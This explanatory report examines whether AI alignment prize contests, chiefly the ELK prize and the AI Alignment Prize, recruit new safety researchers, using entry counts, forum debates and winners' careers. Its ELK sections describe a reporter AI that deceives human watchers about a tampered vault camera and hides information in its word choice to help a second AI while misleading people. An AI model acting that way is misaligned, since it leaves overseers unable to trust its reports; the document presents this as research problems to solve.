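# Alignment Prize Contests as a Way of Recruiting AI Safety Researchers

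## The contests and what counts as recruitment

An AI alignment prize contest is an open call for work on a stated problem in AI alignment, with cash prizes for the entries the organizers rate best. Researchers, nonprofits and student groups have run such contests since 2017. Some organizers mainly wanted ideas, while others said they also wanted to attract people to the field. AI Alignment Awards, for example, whose contest closed in 2023, told readers who had never done alignment research that "you're our main target audience". It is hard to establish whether contests do bring people into the field, partly because "recruit" can mean several things.

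### Alignment and the usual ways in

AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. This is difficult because training rewards behavior, and more than one goal can produce the same behavior. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post for general readers, gives the example of a robot rewarded for putting strawberries in a bucket. If strawberries were the only red things nearby and the metal bucket was the brightest object, the robot may have learned to throw red things at bright ones. Its trainers wouldn't notice until it encountered other red and bright things, such as a person's red nose and a streetlight. In a system more capable than its makers, the same mistake could be catastrophic. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017), announcing the earliest of the contests below, called alignment a "difficult,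 important and under-studied problem".

People usually enter the field by one of four routes. Some start a PhD with a supervisor who works on safety. Some win a research fellowship, a paid and selective program in which a mentor supervises their research for weeks or months. Bishop (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Tackle AI Alignment Research*, reported one at OpenAI scheduled for September 2026 to February 2027. Companies and nonprofits hire some people directly, and others get grants to work independently. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) put the typical grant at $5,000 to $35,000, while *The Alignment Project*, a program of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), offered up to £1 million.

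All four routes choose a person first and then pay for future work, while a contest rewards work already done. OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, used the economists' terms push funding, for money paid up front, and pull funding, for money paid afterward. Contest winners get a payment and a mention in a results post, but they still need one of the four routes to get what a new fellow or employee has, a place in the field for at least some months. A few organizers have tried to provide that next step. ALTER, a research nonprofit, offered $50,000 for the best contribution to one alignment research agenda by October 2023, and said that winners might also be offered a research position to continue the work.

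### Four contests, 2017 to 2023

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded it, and no organization backed it. They asked for technical, philosophical or strategic ideas, published online, and welcomed blog posts as much as papers. They planned to award $5,000 in the first round, but tripled the sum after receiving more than 40 entries (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, *Announcement*, 2018). The second round drew 37 entries (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). When only 12 people entered the third, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) guessed that two and a half months was too short and kept the fourth open until the end of the year. They closed the prize after that round drew 10 entries (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, *Announcement*).

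The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021, ran the biggest contest by prize money, partly to help people understand its research well enough to contribute. The subject was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training an AI to report what it knows, even where a human would believe something else.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the task using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch by camera and approve plans that leave the diamond looking safe. Some of those plans are too complicated for them to follow, and one might lose the diamond and doctor the camera picture. So the trainers add a second output to the AI, the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two different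 reporters would do equally well on those. The direct translator puts the AI's own understanding into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer, which is wrong whenever the tampering would fool that person. Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the direct translator and survive every counterexample ARC had listed. Entries were written proposals, so entrants did not have to train a model.

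The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was also recruiting through ordinary job applications. *ARC's first technical report*, the notice that introduced the ELK report a few weeks before the contest, had the message "we're hiring!" for interested readers. They could therefore apply for a job without entering the contest.

EA UC Berkeley ran the Distillation Contest in spring 2022. The student group, part of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out where money and careers do the most good), invited students to explain a difficult paper or post on alignment more clearly, with a new example or application. Original research was not required. One stated aim was to reach computer science students who had never heard of alignment. The contest received 48 submissions, excluding duplicates, and students at 26 universities took part.

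AI Alignment Awards set two research problems. The first was goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays capable in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal, as the strawberry robot did. The second was the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. The organizers advertised up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry but warned that most prizes would be far smaller. The largest award they made was $16,000.

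| Contest | Open for entries | Organizer | Entries | Awards | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | Nov 3 to Dec 31, 2017 | Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| Round 2 | Jan 15 to Apr 1, 2018 | Mowshowitz and Slepnev | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| Round 3 | Apr 15 to June 30, 2018 | Mowshowitz and Slepnev | 12 (participants) | 2 | $10,000 |
| Round 4 | July 15 to Dec 31, 2018 | Mowshowitz and Slepnev | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |
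| All four rounds | 2017 to 2018 | | about 100 | 17 | $60,000 |
| ELK prize | Jan to Feb 2022 | Alignment Research Center | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 honorable mentions | $274,000 |
| Distillation Contest | Spring 2022 | EA Berkeley | 48 | 17 prizes, 3 honorable mentions | about $9,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 2022 to May 1, 2023 | AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 7 prizes, 5 honorable mentions | about $66,000 |

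The LessWrong wiki entry on the AI Alignment Prize gives the total paid out as $50,000, but the amounts it lists for the four rounds add up to $60,000. The organizers' announcements match the amounts for each round, so $60,000 is right. The Distillation total assumes that the top two winners received the advertised $2,500 and $1,250. The results post for AI Alignment Awards gives the number of $1,000 honorable mentions as five but lists six recipients, so the total is either $66,000 or $67,000.

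The column of entries is a poor guide to how many people took part. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers the 30 proposals that 25 people submitted before mid-January. At that ratio, the full 197 proposals would have come from roughly 165 people. Team entries have the opposite effect. For example, one of the seven final prizes in AI Alignment Awards went to a paper by four people. Award counts are also unreliable, because some people won more than once. Two researchers each won in three of the four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize, so its 17 awards do not correspond to 17 separate careers to follow.

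### Newcomers, safety positions and talent-scouting

A safety position is a job, fellowship, funded independent project or PhD place whose main subject is AI safety. An engineering job at an AI company doesn't qualify if the work is on something else. Prize money doesn't qualify either, even if it's enough to live on for a few months, because it pays for work already finished. If prize money counted, every winner would be a recruit by definition, and there would be no point in investigating whether winning leads to recruitment.

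A newcomer is an entrant who, before the contest, had no paid post, grant, fellowship or PhD place in AI safety. Prior knowledge doesn't matter, so someone who had read and written about alignment every evening for five years, unpaid, would still be a newcomer. This definition is generous, but an outsider can usually check whether an entrant meets it.

Many entrants would not count as recruits even under a generous definition. In the second round of the AI Alignment Prize, four of the five awards went to people whom the organizers listed with the Australian National University and DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, all places where people already worked on alignment. The organizers listed the fifth winner as unaffiliated. One entrant to the ELK prize sat on ARC's board, and his proposals would have earned $15,000 if his seat had not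 made him ineligible. The four-person team that won in AI Alignment Awards included an advisor to the contest, who took no share of the money. None of this was improper, since the contests were open to people in the field and good work was part of what the organizers wanted. But it means that the winners can't all be counted as recruits.

Talent-scouting means using a contest to find people to hire, fund, mentor or recommend. ALTER's possible job offer is one example. Another is the "AI alignment talent search contest" planned in *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas*, which requested questions that bright high school and college students with no background in machine learning could attempt. Searching the entries for such people counts as talent-scouting even if the search finds nobody.

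### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that a contest recruited a person might be making any of these claims:

- The entrant later took a safety position. A dated CV is enough to settle this.
- The entrant was a newcomer. The same CV will do, if it reaches back past the contest.
- The contest caused the move. A person who would otherwise never have taken a safety position is a counterfactual recruit. For a person who would have got there anyway, only later, the contest produced a speed-up. A CV can't tell these two apart, or tell either from coincidence. That takes the person's own account, or a comparison with similar people who didn't enter.
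- The organizer used the contest to find the person. The evidence here is on the organizer's side, in a hiring record or a statement about how the two met.

An entrant can win prize money without being recruited through the contest. Suppose Ruth, who is in the last year of a PhD on AI safety, signs a contract in December 2021 to join a company's safety team the following September. In January a friend sends her the ELK report, and she spends a weekend on a proposal that receives an honorable mention and $1,000. ARC writes to her once, to arrange the payment, and her employer never hears about the proposal. She starts the job in September as planned.

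A year later, Ruth is an ELK awardee on a safety team, so a tally of awardees who went on to safety positions would include her. The other three claims are false. She already had a PhD place in the subject, so she wasn't a newcomer. The contract came first, so the contest didn't cause the move. Nobody found her through her entry.

Suppose instead that Ruth is a physics student with no safety post, who applied for a research fellowship in November and gets in on the strength of that application. She is now a newcomer who entered a contest and then took a safety position, but the contest had nothing to do with her getting it. If ARC likes her proposal and offers her a job, and she takes it in place of the fellowship, the contest has worked as talent-scouting. ARC has gained a colleague it might not have met otherwise, but the field has gained nobody, since she was coming anyway.

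A contest can also recruit people without any talent-scouting, and these cases are easier to miss. A student might submit a weak proposal, win nothing and hear from no one, but find the problem so absorbing that he applies for a PhD on it. His name would not be on any list of winners. The same could happen to someone who never entered. The Distillation Contest's interest form drew 165 people across all universities. Thirty were students at Berkeley, where five of the final submissions came from. Some of those who signed up but never submitted may have gone on reading, and a search that starts from the entries would miss them.

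## Three views of contests as a way to find people

People who have run, entered or criticized alignment contests disagree about whether contests are a good way to find researchers. Some think finding people is the main benefit, more than the ideas submitted. Others think the money mostly goes to researchers already in the field. A third group agrees that the field needs more people but would rather spend the money on teaching them. Most of this argument took place in comment threads, often between people who had entered a contest, and one organizer seems to have changed his mind partway through.

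### A contest as a search for hires

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC". ARC was about a year old and consisted of two people, Christiano and Mark Xu. Karnofsky mentioned in a footnote that he sat on ARC's board, which put him in a good position to know its plans but also gave him a reason to attract applicants. He called himself "a bit desperate" to improve its odds of hiring well.

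Karnofsky reported that ARC worried good candidates were "selecting themselves out" because they overestimated how much experience the work required. He thought that a general technical background was probably very important and that a background in alignment was not. In his view, ARC largely needed people who would keep asking naive questions until they understood the answers. A job advertisement does little to recruit such people once they have decided not to apply.

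One such person commented on Karnofsky's post. A machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience had read for two hours and thought of two strategies. The strategies seemed so easy that the engineer suspected a misunderstanding and didn't want to waste ARC's time with them. Ajeya Cotra, who had co-written the ELK report, suggested emailing a few bullet points, and Xu confirmed that ARC wanted to see them. Without the contest, ARC would probably never have heard of this engineer.

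In its rules, ARC gave a broader purpose than Karnofsky did. It offered $5,000 for any proposal that got past the counterexamples it had already published, and $50,000 for a sufficiently promising one that it had not considered. It also promised to pay for good ideas that it had already had, because it wanted to support people while they learned the problem well enough to contribute. An organization that only wanted ideas would have no reason to do this, but the rule makes sense if ARC was paying for people's progress or for evidence of their ability. Helping people contribute is still a broader aim than finding ARC's next employee, because an entrant who learned a lot from ELK and then joined another lab's safety team would fulfill only the first.

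Karnofsky also wanted people who would never work at ARC to try the problem. Many members of the effective altruism movement spend their time recruiting others, and he thought they would do it better if they had some idea of what alignment researchers do. Ben West, a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, took a week off to try the problem. He felt that within three days he had learned most of what he was going to learn about life as a junior safety researcher. Experience like this helps recruitment indirectly, so it would not appear in a count of entrants who changed jobs.

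### How an entry might lead to a job

*We Should Run More EA Contests*, a post for the same movement, describes how a contest could turn a stranger into a hire, starting with a bounded task. Someone who asks how to try theoretical alignment research will usually be told to read a lot of posts and look for holes in the arguments. Some of the posts are wrong or unhelpful, and working out which ones is part of the job. The ELK contest offered one defined problem in one document, with worked examples of proposals and the counterexamples that defeated them, so an entrant only had to add the next proposal. Karnofsky thought this was much easier than facing an open research problem with no preparation.

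Next, the task lets people test their fit before they give up a job or apply for a PhD. In about thirty hours, they can find out whether they like the work and can do it. Their entry then gives them a visible record of written work, even if they have no degree or contacts in the field. Finally, employers can hire from the pool of entrants. The post's example is a creative writing contest in the movement that drew attention to several talented writers, so any organization that wanted such a writer knew where to look.

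Failure at any one of these steps would spoil the result. The task might have little in common with the job. The record is visible only if the organizer publishes it or passes it on, and a pool of candidates is useful only if somebody is hiring. The test of fit is also harder to interpret for people who don't win. When the Alignment Research Center announced the first ELK awards, one entrant reported having spent a lot of time in "blind alleys". This person wasn't sure whether that reflected on their fitness for the field, but had learned some basics of modern machine learning. Success is easier to interpret. Xu wrote that he would consider a technically trained newcomer a "pretty good fit" for alignment research if they could produce a decent proposal after about thirty hours.

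*We Should Run More EA Contests* describes a contest its author held at a retreat with about 25 people. The author offered $500 for the best idea for a contest, received 11 submissions within 24 hours, and liked the runner-up enough to add a second prize. This shows that people will respond to a small prize when they are already together and the task is short, but it shows very little about finding strangers, since both winners were already at the retreat.

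The same post lists risks of contests, including that people might try to win instead of trying to find out what is true, and that they might stop sharing ideas. One reader replied that they were more worried about large prizes. They had felt obliged to "buy a raffle ticket" in the creative writing contest, spent a few hours on a story, missed the deadline, and concluded that the time would have done more good elsewhere. They suggested narrower contests that call for specialized skills, or prizes for work already done unprompted. Either would distract fewer busy people, but would also be worse at finding people. A prize for past work gives strangers no task to try, and fewer people who don't yet know what they're good at will attempt a narrow contest's task.

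OscarD also made an economic argument for searching this way in July 2026. Prizes suit cases in which nobody can predict who will succeed, because applicants often know things about their own ability that they can't credibly prove in advance. OscarD was writing about research progress, but an employer reading applications from strangers has the same difficulty. OscarD also credited the self-driving vehicle challenges run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with bringing varied talent into that field. OscarD doubted that anyone could specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a conventional prize, but that matters less for recruitment, since a failed attempt can still reveal an able person.

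A commenter under OscarD's post called prizes "great at surfacing talent" and gave the example of an essay competition run by the prediction-market company Manifold and the newsletter ChinaTalk. As far as the commenter could recall, the winner got a job as an editor. The commenter thought that enthusiasts for prizes focused too much on the amount of prize money and too little on pursuing possible entrants and giving them fast feedback. As evidence, the commenter said that Astral Codex Ten's book review contest had been very good at finding writers, while some much larger prizes from Open Philanthropy had been less impressive. These were all writing contests, and an editor can learn most of what they need to know about a writer from an essay. It isn't obvious that a research lab could learn as much about a researcher from thirty hours of work on the diamond-and-vault problem.

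Some supporters of contests hope to attract a different sort of person. In autumn 2022, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, looked at the idea of an alignment prize worth tens of millions of dollars or more, which was meant to interest prominent mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists. Bringing new talent into the field was secondary to finding new approaches to the problem, but the researcher thought that the hours such people spent on a prize could grow into a longer-term interest. The researcher was only "mildly excited" about the idea, had spent about 16 hours on the question, and warned readers to expect mistakes. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had run smaller prizes, had found that people were much more likely to take part when the topic belonged to mainstream research. If so, a contest on an unfamiliar problem will have trouble attracting established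 academics, who have other things to work on, and is more likely to attract engineers who doubt their own abilities.

### The effect of the winners' list

A contest can also show outsiders that they are welcome. After the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, a LessWrong reader commented on the results post, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018), that the prize had prompted them to put some real effort into alignment. The reader was confident that the money wasn't the reason, and guessed that the prize had shown "random amateur LW readers like me" that serious researchers wanted to hear from them. This effect came from the list of winners rather than the original call for entries, perhaps because the list included someone the reader had once argued with on the forum as an equal.

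Later lists had the opposite effect on some readers. *Announcement*, the post in which Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave the results of the fourth round and closed the prize, drew a long discussion of what had gone wrong. One commenter had come to feel that there was no point in entering, because the winners would mostly be established people who would have done the work anyway. This commenter thought that after the first round the prize had come to reward the best recent work on alignment, when it should have paid for work that nobody would otherwise have done. At least two other commenters shared the feeling, although one winner thought that she would probably not have written her essay without the prize, or at least not so soon.

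Another commenter, who had felt discouraged in the second round, noted that the contest had lost about 30 entries between the first round and the fourth. Perhaps 30 people who would not normally have tried alignment research gave it a try, then saw that the winning entries were more polished than anything they could hope to produce.

The subtraction is wrong as it stands because it counts every missing entry as a discouraged beginner. But the timing fits discouragement fairly well. Entries barely fell after the first round, then fell sharply after the second, in which researchers at established institutions took four of the five awards. A short entry period, which Mowshowitz and Slepnev suspected at the time, doesn't explain the drop, since the first round was shorter than the third and the fourth was the longest.

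Explanations other than discouragement also fit. Slepnev thought the first rounds had benefited from novelty. Some early entrants were also submitting work they had begun before the prize existed, and that backlog would have run out no matter who won. Under the results of the first round, one person offered a paper that was about to come out in a book, and another offered an old two-page article that had since grown much longer.

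### The case for paying established researchers

The complaint that winners would have done the work anyway dates back to the second round. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave that round's top award to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, and a commenter asked why a prize intended to stimulate new work should go to a 67-page paper that was already in progress. The reply probably came from Christiano, since its writer spoke of any money saved as his own. He wanted people who did good alignment work to have plenty of money, and said that a rule against paying for work that would have happened anyway would mostly leave the money with him. He added that the rule would give every winner a reason to pretend the prize had made the difference, and that this would be very hard to check.

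Several people agreed with him. One thought an ideal prize would reward useful work that wouldn't have been done without it, but couldn't see how to select for such work without odd side effects. The original critic replied that this paper was so clear a case that it didn't need a precise rule. When an organizer asked how to word a rule, the critic didn't want one, saying people would learn to game it.

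Christiano's answer, if it was his, is a good defense of giving prize money to established researchers. It is a weaker defense of the prize as a way to bring in new people, because it favors a field that pays reliably over that aim. The organizers had seemed to want more than that. In the same results post, they thanked everyone who had entered and told them that "your participation is the whole point".

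A commenter under *Announcement* defended prizes as a way to recruit researchers, while granting that paying top researchers for work they would have done anyway is, by itself, a waste of money. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, a prize has to attract those few, and they won't rearrange their lives for a contest that might not exist next year. They first need to see that the money arrives reliably, and then they need time to learn enough to compete. The commenter thought it plausible that this would take more than a year of prizes. Expecting important new work from strangers within six months would require believing that alignment is fairly easy and that many people are capable of it. The commenter therefore wanted organizers to commit in advance to years of awards, and admitted that this would require a lot of money and trust.

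The prize ended about 14 months after it began, so nobody found out whether a longer-running prize would attract more people. Some comments in the thread suggest that people had started to plan around it. One commenter had missed the fourth-round deadline and had been looking forward to the fifth round. Another, a PhD student, had hoped to enter once there was more worth writing up, but the student already knew the subject well enough to have answered Christiano's earlier call for criticism of his approach. A longer-running prize might have drawn more work from people on the edge of the field without bringing in anyone from outside it.

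Others wanted to change the design. One commenter suspected that people disliked competing against salaried professionals, and suggested two separate prizes. One would be a conventional award to raise the prestige of the field. The other would stay open all year, pay out as soon as an entry was good enough, and deduct any salary or grant the author had already received for the work. A reader of *We Should Run More EA Contests* similarly complained that staff of effective altruism organizations already had reasons to write well, so when they won most of the awards in a prize for the best posts on the movement's forum, the prize did less to bring new writers to notice. In 2026 OscarD suggested that organizers could restrict some alignment prizes to work done outside the leading AI companies, reasoning that cash means more to academics, nonprofit staff and independent researchers. That restriction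 would keep out the best-paid competitors, but beginners would still compete against full-time researchers at universities and nonprofits.

### Why the AI Alignment Prize ended

The official explanation in *Announcement* was that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work, but participation was slowing from round to round, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev didn't think the prize was worth continuing in its current form.

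Slepnev, who comments on LessWrong as cousin_it, gave fuller reasons when readers pressed him. He thought the prize had been small in both money and prestige. More money was available, but people seldom work for a chance of money unless the sum is enormous, and he expected a prize ten times larger to attract mostly bad entries. He considered prestige the stronger incentive, but it depended on participation, so each weak round would make the next one weaker. The main burden of running the prize was time. He had suggested canceling it, and the others agreed. His main reason was that working on a project that isn't growing is no fun, even for an important cause, and he had no good ideas for making it grow.

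One reader doubted the downward spiral because each entrant has a better chance of winning when there are fewer entries, so the number should settle somewhere above zero. The last two rounds drew similar numbers, which look as much like a plateau as a decline. Another comment in the thread described those numbers as a reasonable steady state for a prize of that size.

The later ELK prize advertised a maximum of $50,000, ten times the first prize that Mowshowitz and Slepnev had guaranteed in their second and third rounds. ARC received far more proposals than any round of the earlier prize had drawn, and gave roughly one prize for every six of them, so larger sums evidently don't have to attract mostly junk. But ARC's reputation and its long explanation of a single problem may also have attracted proposals, so it's impossible to say how much of the response was due to the money.

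Slepnev's reasons concern the number of entries and not what became of the entrants, which is odd from the point of view of recruitment. A contest that drew ten entries a round and produced one new researcher a year might have been well worth running. A commenter suggested surveying the applicants. Mowshowitz promised to write up his lessons from the prize within a month and asked people to pester him if he didn't. People reminded him several times, but a reader who later looked for the write-up couldn't find it. The organizers don't seem to have published a count of the newcomers the prize brought into the field.

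### Beginners and gradual rewards

The thread under *Announcement* also contains the best-known argument for using something other than a contest. After reading comments from discouraged entrants, one of the organizers, almost certainly Slepnev, who had been answering their questions throughout, decided that the money would do more good by bringing new people into the field than by rewarding the best work. He wrote that a competition was probably the wrong way to do that because "beginners need gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes", and he suggested something closer to a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. He thanked the entrants for making him realize this.

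The argument is fairly strong from a beginner's point of view. Beginners who enter a contest must do all the work first, without pay, while competing with people who do it for a living. They then get a single answer, usually a rejection. A member of LessWrong's staff said in the thread that producing anything likely to win would have taken about a month, which wasn't possible alongside a job. OscarD argued more generally in 2026 that some people who could do the work are too poor to finance themselves on the chance of a prize, and others are too cautious to try. OscarD proposed combining prizes with upfront funding.

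The researcher at Rethink Priorities raised the same objection to very large prizes. High salaries for alignment researchers might be better, because a salary buys nearly full-time work, while a prize might buy ten hours of optional work. But salaries and prizes reach different people, since nobody offers a salary to a stranger who has shown no sign of ability. A contest could come first and a salary later, which is roughly what Karnofsky had in mind.

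Beginners also get stuck, and a contest has no teacher. One reader of Karnofsky's post wrote that it had made them feel for the first time that they might be able to contribute to alignment, but that the list of counterexamples had so many unfamiliar terms that it became overwhelming. They couldn't tell whether they were a poor fit or should try harder, and the doubt made them reluctant to spend more time on it. They wanted a class of a couple of hours over Zoom where they could ask questions, though they worried about taking up an expert's time. In reply they got directions to some chat groups and a suggestion to pay a tutor.

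This reader's case counts against the view that a contest is an easy way to test fit. The contest had begun to suggest that the reader was a poor fit, but a short conversation might have reversed that result.

However, a contest can be gentler than the one Slepnev ran. His phrase about high stakes describes his own prize well, but it only partly describes the ELK prize run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC invited entrants to ask "dumb questions" in public, offered feedback on rough outlines by email when it had time, and gave partial awards for ideas that fell short of the top prize. It paid eight of the first 25 people whose proposals it judged. Slepnev's AI Alignment Prize also gave feedback, but it paid only a handful of winners each round.

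### The shortage of mentors

Paying for study and mentoring works only if there are enough mentors, and several people commenting on *Announcement* thought the field had too few. One participant proposed paying mentors through the prize itself. If a beginner's entry showed that an experienced researcher had helped substantially, the researcher would get a smaller award. In another version, a person could win a flat prize of a few thousand dollars only once, but could then earn a smaller sum whenever someone they had mentored won. Entrants could cheat by naming a friend as their mentor, and the proposer wasn't sure how serious a problem that would be.

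The main objection was that money wouldn't help, because senior researchers were the scarcest resource in the field and mentoring took time away from their research and from judging grants. Another commenter believed that most people who were able to mentor were already doing so. To ease the shortage, the person who raised the main objection suggested that mentors could take on teams instead of individuals, beginners could help one another, and academics from other fields could teach general research skills. Better introductory material would also help.

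In one reply, however, a researcher offered to spend about four hours a week with newcomers interested in a particular research agenda, but didn't know how to find them. Others urged the researcher to write a post and see who answered. So at least one mentor was available, and the problem was matching mentors with students. A contest might do that quite well, since its entries show who is working on what.

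The alternative, giving feedback to all comers, can be hard to carry out. *Lessons from an ambitious alignment program* is an organizer's account of an open program, without a prize, in which participants spent up to five weeks trying to solve the hard part of alignment. The organizer had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and expected to delegate it to more technical colleagues, but this proved harder than planned. The program began two weeks late and in some disorder, and only about 15 of the 298 people who had signed up took part. The organizer blamed fixable mistakes, so the result doesn't show that open programs can't work, but it does suggest that individual attention is much harder to supply than to promise.

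Contests draw on the same few experts, though. After his week on ELK, West commented on Karnofsky's post that not many people could run such a contest, and that he expected ARC's staff to return to their research within a couple of weeks, as they were entitled to. Judging a weak entry takes less time than mentoring a struggling student, but experts still have to write the problem, answer questions and recognize good ideas from unknown authors. In early 2022, very few people could do that for ELK.

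### Four questions of fact

Part of this dispute is about what prize money is for, which a record of careers won't settle. Someone who thinks established researchers deserve more money can approve of the AI Alignment Prize even if it recruited nobody. The rest of the dispute depends on four questions.

One test is where entrants went on to work. If contests find people, some newcomers who entered should later hold safety positions, at ARC or elsewhere. If polished winning entries mainly scared beginners off, there should be few such people, especially among those who won nothing.

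Critics of the AI Alignment Prize said that it rewarded research the winners had already started and would have done anyway. The same could be true of careers. If a contest attracts people who were already on their way into the field, it may only get them there sooner.

ARC could use proposals to choose whom to hire only if a good proposal was a sign of a good researcher. How well this worked would also depend on how many good researchers would have sent in a poor proposal, or none.

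To be a better way of recruiting than a contest, Slepnev's flat subsidy would have to bring in more people for the same money and the same hours of expert time. The money and expert time spent per recruit are fairly compared with those of programs that pay and supervise beginners from the start.

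## Where entrants to the Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize went

Karnofsky said the main purpose of the ELK prize was to find researchers for ARC to hire, so what its entrants did next is a good test of whether a contest can do that. At least one prizewinner went on to work at ARC and later ran it, but he was already working at OpenAI when he won. Much less is certain about the other winners' careers. The fullest account of how the contest changed anyone's plans comes from a newcomer who is on neither of ARC's lists of winners.

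### The winners ARC named

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced winners twice. In the first announcement, which covered proposals received before January 14, 2022, ARC said there were eight winners but named only seven. Sam Marks won $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri and an entrant who asked to be called P won $10,000 each, and Maria Shakhova won $5,000. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. These prizes total the $70,000 ARC announced, so there were probably only seven winners. ARC may have counted Hilton twice, or included Karnofsky, who was ineligible.

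Alignment Research Center's final announcement, *ELK prize results*, groups the winners by idea. It has 32 names, including P and Karnofsky, but omits Viteri and Mandel. Adding those two and removing Karnofsky gives 33 known winners, 26 of them new since the first announcement.

| Idea | Winners ARC listed, without Karnofsky |
|---|---|
| Reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI | Hoagy Cunningham; Gary Dunkerley; Gabor Fuisz; Curtis Huebner; Dmitrii Krasheninnikov; James Lucassen; John Maxwell; Edmund Mills; James Payor; Mary Phuong; Andreas Robinson; Stefan Schouten; Carl Shulman; Simon Skade; Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar (team) |
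| Penalize a reporter that draws on too much of the AI's internal state | Bryan Chen; Jacob Hilton; Kevin Wang; Maria Shakhova; Thane Ruthenis |
| Compress the internal state before the reporter sees it | Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer (team); P |
| Train reporters for a series of increasingly powerful AIs | Derek Shiller; Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas (team); Oam Patel |
| Require answers to change smoothly | Sam Marks |
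| Use the reporter to make test changes to the AI's internal state | Abram Demski |

Even this list is a little unreliable. ARC told one winner that it had been inconsistent about listing people who won for more than one idea. It also paid David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit for ideas they had proposed before the contest opened, but Dalrymple and Shavit are on neither list. ARC gave no employers or universities, so readers can't tell from the lists alone which winners were newcomers.

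### Who got a prize and who got a mention

To earn a prize and not just a mention, a proposal had to get past ARC's listed counterexamples. The difference between the two could be small, as the most popular winning idea shows. Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter, the part of the AI that answers people's questions, when its answers helped a second AI with a task such as guessing the first AI's internal state. An honest reporter passes on real information about the vault, so its answers should be useful to the second AI.

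A dishonest reporter could also be useful to the second AI by hiding information in its choice of words, while still deceiving the people who read its answers. ARC thought a reporter could essentially always do this, so it gave proposals that failed for this reason only an honorable mention, worth $1,000.

Some entrants anticipated that the reporter might hide information in its answers, so they limited it to a small set of possible answers or required its answers to be consistent with one another. ARC replied that a reporter could still hide information in claims nobody could check, such as claims about the dark side of the moon. But this objection required a further pessimistic assumption about the world, so ARC gave these entrants prizes of at least $5,000.

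ARC published the names of the prizewinners but not of the people who received the 24 honorable mentions. Two people could therefore have submitted the same basic idea, and only the one who anticipated the first objection would have been named.

### Jacob Hilton's move to ARC

Hilton is the clearest case of a winner whom ARC later hired. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, his background is in pure mathematics, with a PhD in set theory from the University of Leeds. He then worked at OpenAI on scaling laws, interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

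Hilton was at OpenAI when he entered the contest and was not new to alignment. He had first posted on LessWrong in 2017. On January 17, 2022, three days after the cutoff for the first round of ELK awards, he published an essay there on truthful language models as a warm-up for aligning more advanced AI. That July he posted a deep learning curriculum for people interested in aligning language models.

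It is uncertain exactly when Jacob Hilton joined the Alignment Research Center (ARC). His author page on ARC's website includes a hiring notice updated in January 2024, so he had probably joined by then, at most about two years after his prize. The notice invited researchers with a theoretical background to apply in the ordinary way. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2024 paper he wrote with Christiano, Mark Xu and Victor Lecomte on defending models against backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model.

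Hilton later became executive director of ARC. He may have taken over while Christiano was technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor. MATS still listed Hilton as executive director in May 2026, but Christiano held the title again by July. In November, Patel (2026) introduced Christiano as head of ARC in *Paul Christiano*. Hilton is still a full-time researcher at ARC.

The prize may have played a part in the hire, but neither MATS's profile nor ARC's staff page mentions it. Hilton and Christiano may well have known each other before Hilton wrote a proposal. Christiano led the language model alignment team at OpenAI before he founded ARC, and according to Patel he invented reinforcement learning from human feedback there, which Hilton also worked on. Even if the prize did lead to the job, ARC would have hired someone who already worked on alignment.

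### ARC's researchers in 2026

The Alignment Research Center's staff page listed five full-time researchers in September 2026: Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Of these, only Hilton is among the 33 known winners.

Lecomte, Wu and Winer could still have entered, because ARC did not name the entrants who received an honorable mention or nothing at all. Winer at least seems to have come to ARC from another field, well after the contest. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account of a two-week visit published nearly four years after the ELK deadline, calls him a physics postdoc. ARC now tries out some candidates in person through visiting positions of one to three months.

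The staff page is also a poor basis for a total. It would omit anyone who joined ARC because of the contest and left before 2026, and anyone who entered, impressed ARC and took a job elsewhere. Xu, who was at ARC during the contest and was still writing papers with its researchers in 2024, is no longer on the page.

### Later work by other winners

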